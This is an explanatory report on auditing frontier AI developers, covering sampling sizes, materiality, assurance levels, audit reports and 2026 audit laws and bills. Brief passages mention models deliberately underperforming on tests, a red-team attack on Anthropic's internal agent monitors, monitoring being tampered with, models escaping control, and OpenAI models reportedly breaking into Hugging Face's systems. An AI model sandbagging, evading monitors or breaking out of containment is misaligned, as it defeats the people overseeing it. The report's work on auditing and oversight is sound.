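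The researchers ran the first two simulations on small programs they had trained themselves, and the third on open-weight language models much smaller than the leading ones. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. The general result is still useful for drafting a protocol, because a developer that refuses to open up its model could sometimes compensate with more queries or computing power. This won't work if the auditor suspects the developer of faking answers.

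An auditor checking the cyber promise mostly needs records, including the full release log, the test results, and identifiers that match the tested version to the released one. The auditor also needs private interviews with the staff who ran the tests, because employees may hold back if a manager is in the room. To judge whether a model is safe enough, the auditor would also need the model itself with its safeguards off, and probably some access to its inner workings in case it was deliberately underperforming.

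The protocol should also cover refusals to share information. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors can. For example, if the developer refused to hand over the test logs for its fifth model, the auditor would treat that model as untested.

### How many records to check

The auditor can check all eight new models, but checking all 640 updates would take a long time. A random sample of the updates can support a claim about the rest.

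Suppose 5% of the updates had broken the rules. The chance that one randomly chosen update is clean would be 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row are clean would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

That is just under 5%. So if the auditor draws 59 records at random and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the updates failed. Ruling out a lower failure rate takes many more records:

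| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Records needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a very large set of records, and an auditor can check slightly fewer when the set is small. With 200 updates in total, 51 clean records would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 5%.

If an auditor samples 59 of 640 update records and finds them all clean, about 30 updates could still have gone untested. If one of those gave a model a powerful new hacking tool, the audit would have missed a serious danger even though its statistic was accurate. Random sampling is good at finding common lapses but can easily miss a single serious one, so the auditor should also identify the riskiest updates and check every one of them.

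The list can also be wrong. If the compliance team supplies a spreadsheet of updates it remembers testing, all 59 records will look perfect. The auditor should draw the sample from the systems that put models into use and choose the records without telling the developer in advance.

The protocol also needs a rule for what happens when the auditor finds a failure. With one failure among 59 records, the auditor can only rule out a failure rate above about 8%. To support the original 5% claim with one failure allowed, the auditor would have needed 93 records from the start. If the auditor instead starts with 59 records, draws 34 more only after finding one failure, and passes the developer if those are all clean, a developer with a 5% failure rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That difference is small, but it grows if the auditor keeps drawing records until the developer passes.

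### How large a failing must be

Auditors call a failure "material" if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the audit report. Financial auditors often start with a rule of thumb, such as 5% of a company's pre-tax profit, and then apply their judgement. AI auditors have no common unit like dollars for measuring failures, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. For now, AI companies decide which failures matter and what to tell the public about them, a practice criticised in a Fortune commentary (2026).

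Suppose the auditor finds two problems. The developer tested its fifth model three days after 20 business customers had started using it. In one of the 59 sampled updates, staff changed a chatbot's tone without recording why the change needed no test. A rule that only counted failures would treat the two problems alike, while letting the developer argue each case afterwards would probably excuse both.

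A better rule would depend on what the failing could have led to. The protocol could count a failing as material if anyone outside the company used a model before the developer knew its cyber capability, or if the missing information could have changed the decision to release. The late test would then be material even if the model turned out to be harmless, because nobody knew that at the time. The missing note about the chatbot's tone would be minor. Enough minor failings should still count as a material one, since a company that forgets its notes 50 times a year does not have a working process.

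*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot with a frontier lab in which auditors would grade each topic and record minor gaps separately. A lab could pass a topic conditionally. The target is for auditors to agree on at least 90% of the topic grades and at least 90% of the judgments about whether there were minor gaps. The pilot would take about 132 hours of the lab's staff time, equivalent to 22 meetings of 90 minutes with four staff members in each.

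The agreement target is a good idea, but 90% is less demanding than it looks. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90% of the time. A pilot should therefore include some cases with known failures and check that both auditors find them.

### How sure the auditor must be

The 95% confidence in the sampling calculation accounts only for chance in which items were sampled, not for forged records or a test that measured the wrong thing. Auditors describe their overall confidence as a level of assurance. In other industries the usual levels are "limited", where the auditor has found no sign of a problem after fairly light checks, and "reasonable", which requires much more evidence.

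Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers:

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Ordinary access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
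| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, staff interviews, repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

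A January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the costs as very uncertain. It suggests that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if people invest heavily in the methods.

For the cyber promise, an auditor at AAL-1 would read the eight test reports, run some tests of their own and mostly trust the reports. At AAL-2, they would also rerun some of the developer's tests and confirm that the developer released the same version it tested. They would look seriously for a secret ninth model only at the higher levels. If the protocol doesn't specify a level, the developer has a strong incentive to buy the cheapest audit and advertise it in the same words as a thorough one.

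The pilots so far don't match these levels exactly. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that the evaluator had access much like an employee's. The access was deeper than AAL-1 usually involves, but the time was short and the scope narrow. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find problems the company has missed, but much weaker evidence that they could vouch for a whole company.

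### What the report should tell readers

An auditor can do careful work and still mislead people with a vague report. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Financial auditors have struggled with a similar problem for decades, because many people believe an audit rules out fraud.

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state the scope, anything left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. On the cyber promise, the main finding might read:

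> The developer tested seven of its eight new models for cyber capability before release. It tested the other one, the fifth, three days after 20 customers had begun to use it, which is a material failing. We checked a random sample of 59 of the 640 updates and found one minor failing. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 8% of all updates had a failing. We did not examine internal models, or judge whether the test was hard enough or whether any model is safe. We give moderate assurance (AAL-2).

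A reader can see from this what the developer did wrong and what nobody checked. An auditor with the same evidence could have reported only that the developer "substantially complied".

The published designs differ most on who can read the report. Homewood and colleagues would give the public only a summary, even under the most thorough approach they suggest, and share detailed results privately with key stakeholders. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information for narrowly defined reasons, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions.

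Details of the hacking tasks can reasonably stay secret. The finding about the fifth model would not help an attacker, so the developer should have no right to remove it. But the developer should see the draft and have a chance to correct factual errors. If it can show that the 20 customers were its own employees, the auditor needs to know before publication.

### When to audit again

A report on last year's models becomes less useful with each release. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for ambitious companies. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing to how fast each thing changes. They would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, conduct a new review after a major release or serious incident, and monitor everyday product changes automatically. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the company continuously.

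Commercial schemes have also started to move away from yearly audits. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines an established security examination with technical tests of AI agents, and the tests are repeated every quarter.

Event-based triggers need to be as precise as the other criteria. Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new" capabilities. In February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Model Republic. Most people would call that improvement meaningful, but Google could argue that a higher score on puzzles is not a new capability.

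The cyber protocol could require a new audit of the release process every year, plus a quick check within 30 days whenever a model scores at least 10 percentage points higher on the hacking tasks than any model the auditor has seen. The audit report should also expire if the developer changes the model's weights or gives it a new tool, and the developer could then no longer advertise the old finding as covering that model. The 30-day and 10-point figures are debatable, but the developer and the auditor would debate them before the release.

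### Would a fixed protocol turn into box-ticking?

Many people who want AI audits worry that a detailed protocol would make the audits useless. Auditors would check whatever is easy to check, developers would arrange their work to pass, and the tests would be out of date within months. The accounting scholar Michael Power made a general version of this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997).

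Suppose, for example, that the protocol for the cyber promise names one set of hacking tasks. Six months later, developers have trained their models on similar tasks, and every leading model gets nearly full marks. The auditor can still confirm that the developer ran the test before each release, and the developer still passes the audit, but the score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

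A vague protocol can also lead to box-ticking. Homewood and colleagues expect this when commitments are so loose that almost any behaviour satisfies them. For example, an auditor with no fixed sample size can check five records and stop.

Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should follow a standard process but be free to choose and change their methods. They point to penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Besides checking a list of known weaknesses, these testers look for new ones and combine small flaws into a serious attack. An AI auditor could likewise follow fixed rules for conducting the audit while using the latest attacks.

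The fixed part of the cyber audit would include rules on who draws the sample, how many records to check, how to match the tested version to the released one, and how to publish exclusions. None of these depends much on how capable the models are. The hacking tasks, the tools the model may use, and how much effort the testers put in would go into a dated annex, revised every few months. The tasks should stay secret from the developer, and Brundage and colleagues suggest planting marked data among them so auditors can later check whether a model has trained on them.

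Letting auditors choose their own methods works well for compliance audits, where most of the rules concern records and dates. It works less well for judging whether a model is safe enough, because the methods then largely determine the result. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A lenient auditor could also choose an easy test.

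Auditors can limit this by writing down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, and by keeping records detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work. After the annex is revised, a model that passed in March could fail in September only because the tasks got harder. For at least one round, the auditor should run the old and new tasks on the same models and publish both scores, so readers can tell whether a model failed because it is more dangerous or because the tasks are harder.

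## What do the laws and bills of 2026 say about audit standards?

Legislators in 2026 mostly left the audit protocol for someone else to write. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for AI, and assigns nobody to write them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license private bodies to assess the largest developers and let each body propose its own tests. A Senate bill from 2025 would have NIST write audit guidelines, but companies wouldn't have to follow them.

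### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed the state's audit law, SB 315, by 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

The audit requirement applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The audit concerns catastrophic risk, so it would not cover bias in a hiring program, for example. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction,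 committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

From 2028 each of these developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. The auditor checks whether the developer did so and met related duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. This is a compliance audit, so a developer that covered all ten topics and kept to its own risk thresholds would probably pass even if those thresholds seemed reckless.

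Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. These rules are sensible but leave some room for conflicts of interest. For example, a firm might earn $1 million a year from auditing a developer and $5 million from advising it on other matters, and it's unclear whether the advisory contract would count as a financial interest. The Act also sets no waiting period between advising a company and auditing it.

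The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or a right to test the model, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it counted as "materials" or negotiate for it.

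The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor doesn't have to give a level of assurance.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues expect for an audit at their moderate level, so the penalty for skipping a first audit could be no more than the cost of a fairly thorough one. The developer would still risk bad publicity and the larger penalty the next time.

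Apart from the audit requirement, Illinois borrowed most of its law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither of those laws has an equivalent audit requirement. An early version of the RAISE Act included a yearly audit, but New York's legislators dropped it. The shared template should still save an Illinois auditor some work, because developers will already have frameworks and reports written for the other two states.

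### Who could say what is "generally accepted"?

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accounting, where in the United States it refers to a set of rules for auditing financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes these rules for audits of private companies. They tell an auditor how to plan the work, gather evidence and remain independent. An AI auditor could borrow much of that, but the rules don't cover how to judge a test for biological weapons.

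Illinois gave its emergency management agency and its attorney general several jobs under the Act, including receiving and reviewing incident reports, but writing audit standards isn't one of them. The phrase could still get its meaning in a few other ways.

Auditors could supply the standard through practice. Each audit report must describe its method, so by the end of 2028 readers will be able to compare several, at least where developers haven't redacted the details. If most auditors use a similar method, it may become generally accepted simply because it is common. But developers choose and pay the auditors, so the method that spreads could be the cheapest.

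A court could also define the standards. The attorney general might sue a developer over a cursory audit and argue that it didn't meet the Act's requirements. A judge would then have to decide what the accepted standards were, probably after hearing experts disagree. The ruling would come long after the first audits and would give the most guidance on whatever had gone wrong in that case.

Alternatively, an outside body such as NIST could publish a standard for auditors to adopt, without any change in Illinois law. Auditors would have a good reason to follow it, since the Act refers to "best practices" and requires each framework to explain how the developer incorporates national standards. An auditor who used another method would have to defend it, but wouldn't automatically have broken the law.

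Illinois also allows a developer to comply with federal rules instead. The emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are close enough to the Act, and a developer can then declare that it will follow one of them. To qualify, a federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. NIST's current guidance doesn't require anyone to have an audit, so it couldn't qualify on its own.

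Illinois has no list of approved auditors either. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. Developers could use the register to see whom they could hire, but auditors would still need a method for conducting the audits.

### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with two more members from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that the pair had released on 4 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

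The bill has two separate checks. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would need that audit too, plus continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) compares with the Illinois law as follows:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment |
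|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, in three years | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, in three years |
| Question | Did the developer meet the Act's rules on frameworks and reports? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's safeguards good enough? |
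| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who approves the assessor | Nobody | Nobody | An Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Source of the method | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" | The IVO's own approved plan, within federal minimum requirements |
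| Maximum penalty for going without | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

All three apply only to developers that have trained a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold, but their financial thresholds would cover different companies. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would need the federal compliance audit but not the Illinois one. A company that earned $600 million a year but spent only $900 million on AI development over three years would need the Illinois audit but not the federal one. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover developers that learned to train dangerous models cheaply.

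Obernolte and Trahan took much of the compliance audit almost word for word from the Illinois text. One useful change would give the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, which should settle whether an auditor may interview the staff who ran a test. They also replaced "standards" with "approaches", which is more honest because it doesn't suggest that accepted standards exist, but it gives the auditor no more help.

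Another part of the bill would give the auditor some help by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If those requirements were firm enough, a developer could no longer pass an audit with a framework that committed it to almost nothing. But the bill would not require any official to write a method for the compliance audit itself, and its minimum requirements for assessments apply only to IVOs.

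### How an IVO would get and lose its licence

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to be in charge. This post is separate from that of NIST's director, who is also the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology.

An organisation that wanted a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. It would have to describe the benchmarks, measures and methods it proposed to use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get developers to correct problems, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was good enough. The Under Secretary could seek advice from panels of experts in particular risks.

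The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of these:

- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO had departed from its plan badly enough to impair its work;
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level;
- its methods had become obsolete;
- it had failed to meet its other duties under the Act.

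If a verified model falls short, the IVO could still keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. An IVO would therefore protect itself by reporting in writing any weakness it noticed. The rule on obsolete methods should also discourage IVOs from repeating a test that every model has learned to pass.

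The timetable is very ambitious. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the minimum requirements for assessments, and would have to invite public comment in that time. NIST took about two years to develop the AI RMF.

There is also no deadline for issuing the first licence. A very large developer's duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for new clients, or later if the developer had only just reached the threshold. An Under Secretary could therefore block the duty by rejecting every application, or delay it by taking years to decide. Congress would learn of this from the Government Accountability Office, which would have to report every year on how many licensed IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

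### Who would write the tests

Under this design, federal officials would set a minimum, and each IVO would write its own method to meet or exceed it. Suppose one applicant proposes to give hacking experts three months with a model whose safeguards are off, and another proposes an automated benchmark that takes a weekend. If the Under Secretary approved both plans, a developer could use either and would have an obvious reason to prefer the faster one.

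The sponsors' approach has advantages. The Under Secretary's staff probably couldn't write good tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks in six months, and any test they fixed in a regulation would be slow to change. Several IVOs trying different methods might find better ones. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would help expose a lenient method if a stricter assessor carried it out.

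Its success would depend mainly on how firm the minimum requirements were. If the regulations required testers, for example, to switch off the safeguards, match the tested version to the released one and report the margin of error, IVOs could compete on the quality of their tests rather than on leniency. If the regulations only required "appropriate" testing, the licence would show little about the assessment behind it.

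The bill gives no duties to NIST or its testing centre. The closest it comes to involving NIST is requiring the Under Secretary to take account of "relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" when setting the minimum requirements. NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift trials would be natural sources. The Secretary of Commerce, who oversees NIST, could also ask it for help. But a future Secretary could ask a consultancy instead, and nobody would have to explain why the regulations departed from NIST's guidance.

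### Weighing benefits against risk

NIST and NTIA both left others to set the limit on acceptable risk, and the FRONTIER Act sets one. An IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

This is a real pass mark, but a very hard one to apply. Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion of benefits in a year, and the catastrophe an IVO is worried about would do $5 trillion of damage. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below:

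$200 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 4%

If one IVO puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the developer passes easily, but if another puts it at 10%, the expected loss is $500 billion and the developer fails. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those estimates for an event that has never happened.

The test would also allow a popular model to be more dangerous than an unpopular one. Two models equally likely to help someone build a weapon could get different results because one had a hundred times as many customers. Many people would accept this, since society already tolerates risks from useful things like cars. Others would object that the people who benefit may not be the ones who might die, and the bill doesn't specify how the IVO should weigh that.

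IVOs would need economists as well as AI testers to do this calculation. The bill requires a description of methods and a "detailed assessment", but it doesn't require IVOs to publish their estimates of benefit, damage and probability. Their reports would be easier to compare if the Under Secretary required this.

### After an assessment

An IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't quietly get an unfavourable report changed after the IVO had finished it. If a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO how it would respond to the recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. Officials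 could ask the Under Secretary to review excessive redactions.

The assessment would cover models that a developer uses only internally, a clear improvement on an audit limited to released products. If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

A bad report wouldn't automatically take a model off the market. The bill doesn't expressly forbid a developer from releasing a model whose safeguards its IVO has judged inadequate, although the regulations could require some corrective action. A separate part of the bill allows a model to be stopped, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

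The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask for a quick hearing on a provisional order, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for it. The developer could also challenge a final order in court.

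Before the Secretary made the finding for a final order, staff would have to apply any methods the Secretary had published for judging such risks. But the Secretary wouldn't have to publish any, so here too the sponsors provided for a measurement standard without assigning anyone to write it.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, sought to add language on containing AI models to the bill after the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kelley (2026) reported this in August in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

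### Should verifiers be immune from lawsuits?

If a catastrophic risk from a model that a licensed IVO had assessed became real, people who suffered losses generally couldn't sue the IVO in federal or state court. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct.

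The exception doesn't cover property damage. If a model disabled a bank's systems and caused $2 billion of damage, the bank couldn't sue the IVO even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the flaw. The bank could still sue the developer, whom this part of the bill doesn't protect.

There is a good case for some immunity. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, while even the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would bring in only several million dollars a year from each client. An IVO with ten such clients could go bankrupt from one lawsuit, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without protection, the organisations best able to do the work might not apply, or might hedge every finding so heavily that the report was useless.

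The case against this is that fear of being sued is one of the main reasons paid auditors are careful. The developer would choose and pay the IVO, which would already give the IVO a commercial reason to be agreeable. NTIA thought in 2024 that a healthy audit market might need auditors to be liable for bad work. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the licence instead. It would forbid IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting things in their reports, but it sets no specific fine for doing so. An IVO that lied could lose its licence, and might also break more general laws on false statements to the government.

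Losing a licence is a serious threat to a firm that hopes to stay in business for decades, but less so to a small firm with two clients, whose owners could close it and start another. A cap on damages would deal with most of the practical problem. For example, an IVO might be liable for negligence up to ten times its yearly fee. Insurers could probably cover that amount, and the IVO would still lose money if it were careless.

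California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let a developer whose model was certified by a state-approved private body use the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates, and also to look for the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because a favourable report wouldn't give the developer a defence.

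The immunity is only for IVOs. The firms that carried out the yearly compliance audits would have no special protection, although their job would be easier and their mistakes would probably do less harm.

### What would happen to the Illinois audits?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Illinois audit clearly falls under outside audits and verification, which also includes any state rule requiring developers to obtain accreditation or give assessors access to a model.

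According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argued that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and its supporters' summary presents uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork. The argument for uniformity is fairly strong for audits. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so ten state audits of the same safety framework would mostly repeat one another and compete for the few people who can do the work.

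President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Jung (2026) wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would still take a compromise between the parties. Obernolte and Trahan made the same argument for their June draft, writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

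That draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July bill overrides state law on fewer subjects but has no end date. A state that disliked the federal audits would have to persuade Congress to repeal it, whereas it could have waited three years for the June draft's ban to expire.

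The timing could leave a gap before federal audits begin. If Congress passed the same text on 1 July 2027, the ban on state audit rules would presumably apply at once, because it has no separate start date, and Illinois couldn't enforce its first audits in January 2028. Developers would have until July 2028 to hire their first federal compliance auditors. IVO assessments would come later still, at least a year after the first suitable licence. Congress could avoid the gap by letting state audits continue until the federal ones began.

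Under the bill, states could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. The word "new" might save the Illinois law, because Illinois could argue that an obligation it enacted in 2026 wasn't new. Developers would reply that "enforce" makes little sense unless Congress meant to block existing laws too. Their reading seems to fit the bill's purpose better, but a court would have to decide.

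States would keep some influence. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for federal penalties. States could also still set rules for the AI systems their own governments buy. A large state might therefore require a thorough audit report from any developer that wanted to sell it a model.

Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the last action as the House's referral of the bill on 23 July to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the parts in its area, the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Subramanyam had wanted a committee to debate and amend it in September. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

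### The bill that would give NIST the job

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the current version of the VET AI Act, *S. 2615* (2025), in the U.S. Senate on 31 July 2025. The bill would require NIST's director to develop, within a year of enactment, voluntary guidelines for both internal and external "assurance" of AI systems. External assurance means an independent evaluation by a third party, to check a company's claims or to find serious errors in its testing, risk management or governance.

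NIST would have to recommend how often such checks should happen, how broad they should be, and what minimum information and technical resources the assessor should get. It would also advise on disclosing results, correcting problems and protecting confidential material. These topics cover much of an audit protocol, but nothing specifically requires NIST to define how serious a failing must be to count, or how confident an assessor must be in the finding, though it could include both.

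Hickenlooper's definition of independence is stricter than Illinois's. The assessor couldn't share an owner or an employee with the company, and would have to be able to show that it is financially independent of the company. The assessor would also need expertise in privacy, security and AI risk management, and familiarity with the type of system under review.

The guidelines would have to address privacy, harm to individuals, data quality, documentation and governance, but not catastrophic risk. NIST could add it, because the bill directs the agency to consider how risky each system is, but an Illinois auditor concerned about biological weapons might find little guidance on them.

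The Secretary of Commerce would have 90 days after NIST published the guidelines to set up a committee of up to 20 people on the qualifications assessors should have. Its members would include AI developers, professional accreditors, unions and civil rights groups. The Secretary would also have to study whether there were enough capable assessors, and whether laboratories NIST already accredits could do some of the work.

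If Congress had passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the guidelines would have been due on the day the Illinois audits begin, and the committee's advice on qualifications could have been due as late as the end of March 2029. The first auditors would have had to start without either, but they could have adopted the guidelines in their second year. The term "generally accepted auditing standards" would then have had a much clearer meaning.

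The guidelines would also be useful to federal officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary would need minimum requirements for assessments and could draw on NIST's, which would already have gone through at least 30 days of public comment. But the two bills don't refer to each other, and if both became law on the same day, the Under Secretary's regulations would be due about six months before NIST's guidelines.

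The Senate referred the VET AI Act to its Commerce Committee when Hickenlooper introduced it. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire with this Congress unless both houses pass it first. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August 2026, a law against publishing sexual deepfakes and other intimate images without consent.

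## Who decides which auditors are fit to audit?

Nobody is yet responsible for approving the auditors of frontier AI developers. Illinois sets conditions for these auditors but keeps no list of firms that meet them, and Congress has not passed the bill that would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). In other industries, accreditors approve auditors. NIST accredits laboratories in many fields, but apparently not for testing AI models.

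Approving auditors does not by itself make their reports accurate. The Indian state of Gujarat certified its pollution auditors, and they still reported many dirty factories as clean. Most of the false reports disappeared in an experiment in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors and other experts rechecked the auditors' work.

### Who checks the checkers?

Schellman audited Anthropic's management of AI risk and issued the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private American accreditor, had examined Schellman and accredited it for this work. ANAB and accreditors from other countries check one another under an international agreement, because no higher body oversees them.

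ISO and IEC publish a standard for each layer:

| Standard | Whom it covers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | ANAB |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Schellman |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The same bodies, when they certify AI management systems | Schellman, though ISO and IEC published it six months after the certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop, provide or use AI | Anthropic |
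| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Nobody, because the certificate didn't require a laboratory to test a model |

Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditor may not sell the services it accredits others to provide. It reads the applicant's procedures, checks the staff's qualifications and watches them carry out a real audit. If satisfied, it accredits the firm for a defined scope. It then checks the firm at least every two years and repeats the full assessment within five.

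ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to the general standard for certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the certifiers' staff need their own competence criteria because certifying AI management systems is a new market. According to a note from ISO/IEC (2025), accreditors can use the document as their criteria.

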